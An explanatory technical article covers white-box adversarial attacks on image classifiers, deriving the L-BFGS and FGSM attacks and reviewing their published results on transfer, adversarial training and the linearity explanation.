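# White-box adversarial attacks on deep learning, from L-BFGS (2013) to boundary projection (2019)

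## What a white-box attack computes

In a white-box adversarial attack, the attacker knows a neural network completely, including its weights, and uses that knowledge to calculate a small change to an input, usually an image, that makes the network misclassify it. The altered input is called an adversarial example, a term that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Over the next six years, researchers published a series of white-box attacks. They differ in speed and in the size of the changes they need, but they all calculate how much the network's output changes when a pixel changes.

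White-box attacks are studied partly because they could be used against real systems. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives self-driving cars and malware detectors as examples of systems that an attacker would have reason to fool. Attacks are also used to measure robustness. An attack that succeeds with a change of a certain size shows that the network is no more robust than that, but a failed attack shows little, because a better one may succeed. This is much of the reason researchers worked to improve the attacks.

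### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and most papers divide these by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. A greyscale image of *h* by *w* pixels gives *hw* numbers, and a colour image gives three times as many because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

This list, $x$, passes through a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits, $z$. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

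$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label, $C(x)$, is the class with the highest probability, which here is class one.

A loss is a single number that measures how badly the output fits the right answer. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, $J = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if class one is correct and 2.41 if class three is correct. Training repeatedly computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, using many labelled images, and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

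### The input gradient

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes those derivatives, works from the loss back towards the image. Suppose a layer receives a vector $u$ and computes $a = Wu + b$, and suppose the algorithm has already worked out $\delta$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $a$. The chain rule then gives two results:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial W} = \delta u^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial u} = W^{\top}\delta$$

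Training uses the weight derivative to correct $W$. Backpropagation also requires the derivative with respect to $u$, because $u$ is the output of the previous layer. In the first layer, however, $u$ is the image. Ordinary training stops there because it does not update the image. An attacker does one more matrix multiplication to obtain the input gradient, $\nabla_x J$.

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier attacks as taking the gradients that training would use to update the network and using them to update the input instead. The weights stay fixed. If the input gradient is 3 at some pixel, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. This estimate holds only close to the image at which the attacker computed the gradient.

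A gradient call, one forward and one backward pass through the network, is the usual unit for measuring an attack's computation. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), who introduced boundary projection in *Walking on the Edge*, checked that this unit is fair for comparing attacks. On a large network, 100 iterations of each of five attacks took between 1.08 and 1.53 seconds per image, so computing the gradient takes most of the time, whatever the attack then does with it.

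The same paper describes a problem with the cross-entropy loss. The derivative of this loss with respect to the true class's logit is $p_y - 1$. When a network gives the right class a probability of 0.9999, that derivative is only −0.0001, and the entire input gradient shrinks with it, so the loss is nearly flat where the attack has to start. A common remedy is to use the gradient's direction and ignore its length.

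### What the attacker knows and wants

White-box access here means knowledge of the network's structure and trained weights. Some definitions, such as the one in *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2017 history of the field, also include the training data. The attacks don't need it, because structure and weights are enough to simulate the network and differentiate it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and record the labels or probabilities the network returns. *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision* (Xu, Lu and Wang, 2025) lists the two ways to attack without access to the gradient: estimate it from many queries, or attack a substitute network and rely on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another.

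Carlini and Wagner call the assumption that an attacker has full access to the network "conservative and realistic", because a substitute network can be attacked in place of one whose weights are secret. The assumption also suits people testing their own network, since they have the weights and want to know the worst case.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the network outputs any wrong class, so the attacker raises the loss for the true class. A targeted attack must make the network output a specific wrong class chosen beforehand, so the attacker lowers the loss for that class. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target. Carlini and Wagner therefore report each attack's results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. An attacker can also turn a targeted attack into an untargeted one by trying every wrong class and keeping the result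 closest to the original input.

### Measuring the change

"Small" needs a definition. Take an image of four pixels and an altered copy:

$$x = (0.20,\ 0.50,\ 0.90,\ 0.40), \qquad x' = (0.50,\ 0.50,\ 0.50,\ 0.40)$$

The perturbation is the difference, $r = x' - x = (0.30,\ 0,\ -0.40,\ 0)$. Three measures of its size, or distortion, are in common use:

- The L0 norm counts the changed values: 2. (Strictly speaking it is a count and not a norm, but the name has stuck.)
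- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change: $\sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.40^2} = 0.50$.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: 0.40.

A perturbation that shifts all four pixels by 0.25 also has an L2 norm of 0.50, but its L-infinity norm is smaller, at 0.25, and its L0 norm is larger, at 4. Minimising L0 produces a few conspicuous specks, while limiting L-infinity allows a faint pattern over the whole picture.

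None of the three norms matches human perception well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large distortion under all of them, even though a viewer would not notice. Carlini and Wagner use these norms because earlier work did, and decline to say which is best. Zhang and colleagues think measuring imperceptibility is arguably as hard as classification.

Papers also report perturbation sizes on different scales, so their figures can't always be compared directly. Szegedy and colleagues divide the L2 norm by the square root of the number of pixels, which makes their figures look small beside later ones. *Generating Adversarial Perturbation with Root Mean Square Gradient* (Xiao, Pun and Zhou, 2019) sets an L-infinity limit of 10, which makes sense only for pixel values that run from 0 to 255. On a 0-to-1 scale, that limit is about 0.04.

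### Two optimisation problems

The attacks divide according to what the attacker fixes in advance. A fixed-budget attack starts from a largest permitted distortion, $\varepsilon$, and does as much damage as it can within that limit:

$$\min_{x'}\ p_y(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

A minimum-distortion attack insists on an error and makes the change as small as possible:

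$$\min_{x'}\ \|x' - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x') \ne y$$

In both problems, $x'$ must remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker maximises the probability of the chosen class $l$ in the fixed-budget problem and requires $C(x') = l$ in the minimum-distortion problem.

Zhang and colleagues describe both forms and score them differently. They score a fixed-budget attack by its success rate at each budget, which is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. They score a minimum-distortion attack by its average distortion, which means little unless the success rate is close to 100%. Knowing the smallest successful distortion for every image is enough to calculate the success rate at any budget, by counting the images whose distortion falls below it. Conversely, running a fixed-budget attack at many budgets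 and keeping the smallest that works for each image gives an estimate of the minimum distortion, but this takes a lot of computation.

An attacker usually cannot find an exact solution. A deep network's loss is not convex, so it can have many local minima, and an attacker who follows the gradient downhill may end in a poor one. The minimum-distortion problem is harder still because the label $C(x')$ stays constant until the image crosses a decision boundary, where the predicted class changes abruptly. The label therefore has no useful gradient, and the attacker needs a smooth substitute such as the loss. The attacks differ in large part in how they handle this substitution.

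Biggio and Roli regard it as a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. A real adversary who may change an input by some amount has no reason to change it less, and will prefer an error that the network makes with high confidence. They consider minimum distortion good for studying how sensitive a network is, but think security testing calls for the strongest attack at each of a range of distortion budgets. That seems right for security, but minimum-distortion attacks are still useful there, because choosing a sensible range of budgets requires some idea of the distortion at which errors begin.

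### The test images

The experiments repeatedly use three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, each with 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each with 32 × 32 pixels and three values per pixel, or 3,072 values. ImageNet contains photographs of varying size, and its standard recognition task has 1,000 classes. Researchers scale or crop the photographs to fit the network, commonly to 224 × 224 pixels or, for Inception v3, to 299 × 299, or 268,203 values.

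L2 figures from different datasets aren't directly comparable, because the L2 norm of a change depends on the size of the image. Changing every value of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 2.8, while the same change to an image for Inception v3 gives about 52. Changing every value of the Inception v3 image by just 1/255, the smallest step that an image file can record, gives an L2 norm of about 2.

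An L-infinity budget that suits one dataset may be too large for another. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) allow a change of 0.25 per pixel on MNIST because each pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink". People can still read the digits after such a change, but it would be obvious on a photograph.

### Attacks before deep learning

Adversarial examples were studied before they had that name. Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, studied the evasion of spam filters. The filters were linear, meaning that they added up a weight for each word and compared the total with a threshold. The evader disguised words that counted against the message and added words typical of legitimate mail, starting with the largest weights to change as few words as possible. This is already a white-box attack,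 because the gradient of a linear score with respect to its input is its list of weights.

In September 2013, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues) showed that nonlinear classifiers, which many researchers had hoped would resist evasion, could be evaded too. Early that year Šrndić and Laskov, who also co-wrote this paper, had reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against one nonlinear classifier, but they had designed that strategy with linear classifiers in mind. The new attack limits how far the input can move from the original. It follows the gradient of the classifier's score downhill from "malicious" towards "legitimate", and whenever a step exceeds the permitted distance, it projects back to the edge of the permitted region.

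The main test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, which the classifiers judged by counts of structural keywords. Since removing content can break a file, the attacker could only add keywords. Against a linear classifier, five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade detection. A small neural network at first looked much more robust, because its score was so flat far from the boundary that gradient descent stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate examples, evasion became much more frequent. So even before the literature on attacking deep networks began, a classifier had looked robust because the attacker lacked a useful gradient.

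Three months later, Szegedy and colleagues attacked deep networks for a different reason. They wanted to know what a network had learned about objects, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its classification. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected visible changes to the object or its background but found almost imperceptible ones. Their attack is the earliest of the eleven below.

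| Attack | Authors | First release | Main norm | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS attack | Szegedy and colleagues | December 2013 | L2 | Minimum distortion |
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | Goodfellow and colleagues | December 2014 | L-infinity | Fixed budget |
| DeepFool | Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard | November 2015 | L2 | Minimum distortion |
| Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) | Papernot and colleagues | November 2015 | L0 | Minimum distortion |
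| Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) | Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio | July 2016 | L-infinity | Fixed budget |
| Carlini–Wagner | Carlini and Wagner | August 2016 | L0, L2, L-infinity | Minimum distortion |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | Madry and colleagues | June 2017 | L-infinity | Fixed budget |
| Momentum iterative FGSM | Dong and colleagues | October 2017 | L-infinity | Fixed budget |
| Decoupling direction and norm (DDN) | Rony and colleagues | November 2018 | L2 | Minimum distortion |
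| Root mean square gradient (RMSG) | Xiao and colleagues | January 2019 | L-infinity, L2 | Fixed budget |
| Boundary projection (BP) | Zhang and colleagues | December 2019 | L2 | Minimum distortion |

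## L-BFGS, 2013: the search for the smallest change

Computer vision researchers generally assumed that a network which recognises an image will also recognise every image very close to it, because a tiny change to the pixels does not turn one object into another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by looking for the nearest image that the network would put in a different class. For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, they posed the problem

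$$\min_r\ \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+r) = l, \qquad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

This is the targeted form of the minimum-distortion problem. An optimiser can easily enforce the condition that every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, known as a box constraint, by clipping any value outside that range. The label condition is much harder to enforce, partly because the label has no useful gradient. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) also note in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that an attacker can meet a distortion limit by shrinking the perturbation, but no such projection makes a network output a chosen label.

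### A penalty in place of the label

Szegedy and colleagues therefore dropped the label condition and minimised a sum of two terms:

$$\min_r\ c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x+r,\ l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

The loss is computed for the target label, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily distance from $x$ is penalized. If $c$ is large, the minimum lies so close to $x$ that the network's prediction doesn't change, while a small $c$ puts the minimum well inside the target class, further from $x$ than necessary. The smallest change comes from the largest $c$ at which the attack still succeeds.

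The original paper describes this as a search for the minimum $c$, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) repeats the phrase. The phrase doesn't fit the formula, but it would if $c$ multiplied the loss, as it does in the version that *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) writes out in full and in Carlini and Wagner's later reworking of the attack.

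### How L-BFGS works

L-BFGS is a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, much older than the attack. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope, which gives a direction but not a good step length. Newton's method also uses the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Suppose the slope along some direction is −3, and after a step of 0.1 it is −2. The slope is rising by 10 per unit, so it should reach zero, at the minimum, after another 0.2.

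With many variables, describing the curvature takes a matrix with an entry for every pair of variables. Tabacof and Valle attacked images of 146,523 values, for which the matrix would have about 21 billion entries. The BFGS algorithm, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, estimates the curvature from successive gradients instead of calculating second derivatives, which makes it a quasi-Newton method. L-BFGS, the limited-memory version, also avoids storing the matrix. It keeps only the last few steps and the corresponding changes in gradient (15 pairs in Tabacof and Valle's implementation) and calculates each new direction from them. A variant for box constraints also checks which pixel values have reached 0 or 1, holds them there and optimises the rest.

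### One search, step by step

Take an invented classifier with two classes. The logit of the target class starts 4 below that of the true class, which gives the target a probability of 0.02. Moving the image in the best direction raises the difference by 10 per unit of L2 distance, so the boundary is 0.4 away, though the attacker does not know this. Carlini and Wagner write the attack with the distance squared. In that form, L-BFGS has to find the distance $d$ that minimises $c\,d^2 + \log(1 + e^{4-10d})$, and the attacker runs it for one value of $c$ after another:

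| c | Distance moved | Probability of target class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.19 | Fails |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.41 | Fails |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 | Succeeds |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.51 | Succeeds |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.46 | Fails |

The attacker halves $c$ until the attack succeeds, at $c = 4$. The best value must then lie between 4 and 8, and each further run halves that interval. After five runs, the closest adversarial example is 0.41 away from the original input, and a few more runs would reduce that distance to just above 0.40.

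Tabacof and Valle follow this procedure but put the constant on the loss, so they double it where this example halves it. They allow L-BFGS up to 150 iterations per run and start each run from the perturbation that the previous run found. The attacker has to repeat the search for every image. Rony and colleagues found that the best constants in the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has the same two-term structure, ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ across MNIST images, a factor of about 65,000.

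### Why the answer is only approximate

The invented loss is convex, so it has a single valley, and L-BFGS reaches the bottom from any starting point. Each run therefore finds the lowest loss possible at the distance it reaches, and the search over $c$ passes through all of these best trade-offs, including the one on the boundary. This is why Szegedy and colleagues call the method exact for convex losses. The claim needs a small qualification when there are more than two classes. The loss then also depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other classes, so the path of lowest loss may not enter the target class at its nearest point.

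A deep network's loss is not convex, so the distance L-BFGS finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum. Tabacof and Valle show that the untargeted problem isn't convex even for a linear classifier. With several classes, misclassified images lie on different sides of the correctly classified ones, so an attacker who wants the true minimum has to try each wrong class. Tabacof and Valle judged that this would take too much computation on ImageNet and drew target classes at random.

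### The first results

Szegedy and colleagues report finding a very close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. In their best-known demonstration, they altered randomly chosen images so that AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled each one "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the distortion (the root mean square change per pixel) averaged 0.006508 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an image file. They also altered images of cars so that a car detector no longer recognised them. The detector was built on a network of about a billion parameters, trained on ten million unlabelled YouTube images.

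According to Akhtar and Mian, the result was startling because vision researchers were coming to believe that distances between a deep network's internal features approximate the differences people see. The attack produced pairs of images that looked the same to a person but that the network assigned to unrelated classes.

The detailed measurements come from MNIST and six simple classifiers. Three are linear and differ only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two are networks with two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The sixth is a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The average distortion needed to make a classifier misclassify every training image ranged from 0.058 for the 100-unit network to 0.14 for the linear classifier with the strongest decay, or about 1.6 to 3.9 as plain L2 norms.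 The 100-unit network was the easiest to fool even though it misclassified only 1.64% of ordinary test images, while the linear classifier that was hardest to fool misclassified 20%.

Random noise did far less damage. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the size of a typical adversarial perturbation. People could hardly read the digits, but the model still classified 51% of them correctly. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, and random sampling almost never finds a harmful direction.

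### Do different networks share adversarial examples?

Next, Szegedy and colleagues fed the adversarial examples made for each classifier to the other five, and discovered that the examples transfer between classifiers. Each row of the table gives the percentage of one classifier's examples that each of the six got wrong, and the last column gives the average distortion.

| Made for | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder | Distortion |
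|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear, strong | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| 100-unit network | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
| 200-unit network | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |

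The off-diagonal error rates range from 2% to 87.1%, and half are below 22%. Some of the middling rates are not evidence of transfer. For example, the linear classifier with strong weight decay misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for the 100-unit network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images.

The highest error rates come from examples with the largest perturbations. Examples made for the medium-decay linear classifier fooled the weak-decay one 87.1% of the time, while those made for the weak-decay classifier, which had smaller perturbations, fooled the medium-decay one 11.7% of the time. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 produced no errors in either of the two-layer networks, while adversarial perturbations of the same size, made for a different classifier, produced error rates of 35.9% and 27.3%.

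All six classifiers had been trained on the same images, so a second experiment split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000. Two networks of different shapes were trained on the first half, and a third, with the same shape as one of them, was trained on the second. At minimum distortion, examples made for a network trained on one half caused error rates of 5.1% to 8.2% in networks trained on the other, compared with about 2% for ordinary test images. Szegedy and colleagues then enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing their direction. Error rates between networks trained on different halves rose to between 22% and 50%, and those between the two networks trained on the same half reached 96% and 98%. Noise of the same size still caused error rates below 3%.

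The paper's claim that "a relatively large fraction" of adversarial examples carries over to other networks is therefore too strong for the smallest perturbations. The attack stops as soon as the image crosses one network's boundary, so any network whose boundary is slightly further out still classifies the image correctly. The enlarged perturbations are better evidence of transfer, and they show that the networks share harmful directions more than particular adversarial images.

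Later measurements on larger networks are just as uneven. In *Perturbation Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in the Spatial Domain*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve made L-BFGS examples on ResNet50 and found transfer rates of 32% to AlexNet, 20% to VGG16 and only 9% to ResNet152, the most similar of the three to ResNet50. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) does report strong transfer within families, for example from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201, but notes that an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture may not have a similar model available. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites 2021 work by Katzir and Elovici showing that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given example will fool an unseen model.

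### The "pockets" explanation

Szegedy and colleagues offered a possible explanation for why a network can generalise well to new images and yet misclassify slightly altered versions of almost all of them. They suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" of the input space, lying near virtually every test image but almost never appearing in a test set. They compared these examples with the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line although a number drawn at random is almost never rational. They said that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur.

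The analogy can't be literally true, because a network's scores change continuously with the image. If a wrong class leads by some margin at one point, it also leads throughout a small region around that point. The same holds for the correct class, so a confidently recognised image has some space around it with no adversarial examples. The size of the pockets remains an open question.

Tabacof and Valle measured this by adding noise to adversarial images and checking whether the network still gave the same wrong answer. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two on MNIST and one on ImageNet, and tried 100 random draws at every noise level. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial perturbation to move the images completely out of the wrong region. The regions around the original images were even more stable, but the adversarial images were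 clearly not isolated points. Goodfellow and colleagues had already rejected the idea of pockets in 2014 in favour of an explanation based on the linearity of networks.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. For the eight layers with weights, the bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, leaving aside the normalisation layers. These are worst cases, so a large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small one would rule them out within a certain distance. The paper proposes penalising the bounds during training but does not test this proposal.

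### Training on adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues also tested an early form of adversarial training. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training set. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The error fell only when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers and trained the layers above on the results. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most. These error rates are for ordinary images, and the paper doesn't report whether the trained network was harder to attack.

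The attack's long running time limited its use, because each trial value of $c$ needs its own L-BFGS run and each run computes many gradients. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed the attack on a laptop at more than 2 seconds per image for a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network. They give no time for ImageNet and say that the method does not scale to large datasets. At 2 seconds each, adversarial examples for the 60,000 MNIST training images would take 33 hours to generate, and they would soon be out of date because the network's weights change throughout training. The single-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues published a year after L-BFGS took 10 milliseconds on the same MNIST network and 180 milliseconds on the same CIFAR-10 network.

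## FGSM, 2014: one step along the sign of the gradient

In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It fixes in advance how much each pixel may change, rather than searching for the smallest possible change, and takes a single step computed from one gradient. The method was fast enough to make adversarial training practical. It also supported a new and still disputed explanation of adversarial examples, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

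### Deriving the step

Write $g$ for the input gradient $\nabla_x J$. For a small perturbation $r$, the loss is approximately

$$J(x+r) \approx J(x) + g^{\top} r = J(x) + \sum_i g_i r_i$$

FGSM treats this approximation as exact and maximises it inside an L-infinity box, where no $r_i$ may be larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction. Each pixel value adds its own term to the sum and has its own limit, so the attacker can choose every $r_i$ separately. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is to brighten by the full $\varepsilon$, and if it is negative, to darken by the full $\varepsilon$. The result is

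$$r = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

If the loss is linear within the box, the FGSM step raises it by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, and no other perturbation in the box raises it more.

An L2 budget gives a different answer because the pixels now share one allowance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g^{\top} r$ is at most $\|g\|_2 \|r\|_2$, and it reaches that value only when $r$ points in the same direction as $g$. The best step is therefore the normalised gradient, $r = \varepsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$, which spends most of the allowance on the most sensitive pixels. Take a three-pixel image with gradient (3, −1, 0.5):

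| Step | Perturbation | Largest change | L2 norm | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | (0.100, −0.100, 0.100) | 0.100 | 0.173 | 0.45 |
| Gradient, same L2 norm | (0.162, −0.054, 0.027) | 0.162 | 0.173 | 0.55 |
| Gradient, same largest change | (0.100, −0.033, 0.017) | 0.100 | 0.107 | 0.34 |

Taking the sign discards the gradient's magnitude, so FGSM avoids the problem of tiny gradients in very confident networks. But it also moves pixels that hardly matter by the full $\varepsilon$, which makes its L2 distortion large compared with that of later attacks.

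### Why many small changes add up

An 8-bit image file discards brightness differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should ignore changes that small. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that even a linear model with enough inputs cannot. Suppose the model's score is $w^{\top}x$, with $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$. Adding the perturbation $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$ to the input raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

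For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, $n$ is 150,528. If the average magnitude $m$ of the weights is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.007, the score rises by about 10.5. If the score is the log-odds of a class, a rise from −5 to 5.5 takes that class's probability from 0.7% to 99.6%. A perturbation with random signs changes the score very little because its effects mostly cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical change is $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.03. The aligned perturbation changes the score $\sqrt{n} \approx 388$ times as much. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' earlier finding that random noise does far less damage than an adversarial perturbation.

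Designers keep deep networks nearly linear because this makes training easier. Many networks use units that are linear on either side of a threshold, and others are carefully tuned to keep smoothly curved units in the range where they are closest to linear. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected a step derived from a linear approximation to fool deep networks too.

### The first results

They tested a softmax classifier, which has a single linear layer, and maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

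| Model | Test images | ε | Error after FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be wrong 90% of the time, so FGSM made the maxout networks about as inaccurate as guessing, while their predictions still had very high confidence. The CIFAR-10 images were preprocessed, so their budget $\varepsilon$ is not on the 0-to-1 scale. It was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed values, which was about 0.5.

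The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, recognised the original but labelled the image a gibbon, with high confidence, after one FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.007$. On GoogLeNet's pixel scale, this is the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so each pixel value moves by about one brightness level. The noise pattern usually printed beside the two pictures is much stronger than the real one because it has been amplified for display, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrate the panda result on one image and give no error rate for ImageNet.

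### Adversarial training becomes practical

Unlike L-BFGS, FGSM is fast enough to generate new adversarial examples at every update of the weights, for roughly the cost of one extra gradient call. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss after an FGSM step:

$$\tilde{J}(x,y) = \alpha J(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\, J\big(x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)),\ y\big)$$

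$\alpha$ was 0.5 in all the experiments. On ordinary MNIST test images, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.782% with it.

The effect on robustness was much larger. The error on FGSM examples with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples made for an ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, so the improvement extended to examples made from another network's gradients. When the trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

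Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection. Networks trained with $\pm\varepsilon$ added at random to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and those trained with uniform noise between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ misclassified 90.4%. The linear argument predicts this, since random noise barely changes the score and so rarely gives the network a harder image to learn from.

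The derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so each training update holds the perturbation fixed and doesn't account for how an attacker would respond to the new weights. The low error was also measured against the same one-step attack that the network trained on. Wiyatno and colleagues report that researchers later traced the apparent robustness to gradient masking, which other attacks can circumvent.

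### What linearity accounts for

If networks are nearly linear, adversarial examples should fill broad regions instead of scattered pockets, because any large enough step with a positive dot product with the gradient should raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST image along the FGSM direction and recorded a maxout network's logits. The logits changed piecewise linearly, and the network gave the same wrong label over a wide range of $\varepsilon$.

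"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose response is strong only near a stored point. FGSM still produced an error rate of 55.4%, but the network's average confidence in its mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. This supports the idea that linear behaviour causes the confident errors. RBF networks aren't an easy defence, though, because they generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that resisted attack had high error even on their training data.

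The linear account holds that adversarial examples transfer because models trained on the same task learn similar weights, which makes them sensitive to the same directions. To test this, the researchers generated examples on a maxout network and gave them to the softmax and RBF classifiers. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. The gap favours the linear account, but 54.3% is still far above the one in nine expected by chance. The RBF network may be partly linear, as the researchers suggest, or some digits may simply resemble each other.

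Two other explanations for adversarial examples found little support. Averaging twelve maxout networks did not remove the effect of individual networks' quirks, since the ensemble misclassified 91.1% of examples made against it. A generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, misclassified 97.5%.

### Does a larger input make attacks easier?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the $\varepsilon m n$ argument leaves out the growth of the ordinary score $w^{\top}x$, which is also a sum over $n$ pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as $n$ increases, the score also grows in proportion to $n$, so the perturbation's effect does not grow relative to it.

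They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, one on 28 × 28 images and one on the same images enlarged to 200 × 200. Both classifiers had an error of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took L2 distortions of 4.6 and 31 respectively, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many pixels did not make the attack easier.

The disagreement is over how fast the ordinary score grows with the number of pixels, $n$. Enlarging a digit only repeats information already there, so the score and the perturbation's effect grow at the same rate. But if the pixels' contributions to the score largely cancel, as they do with random weights, the score grows only like $\sqrt{n}$ and a larger input does help the attacker.

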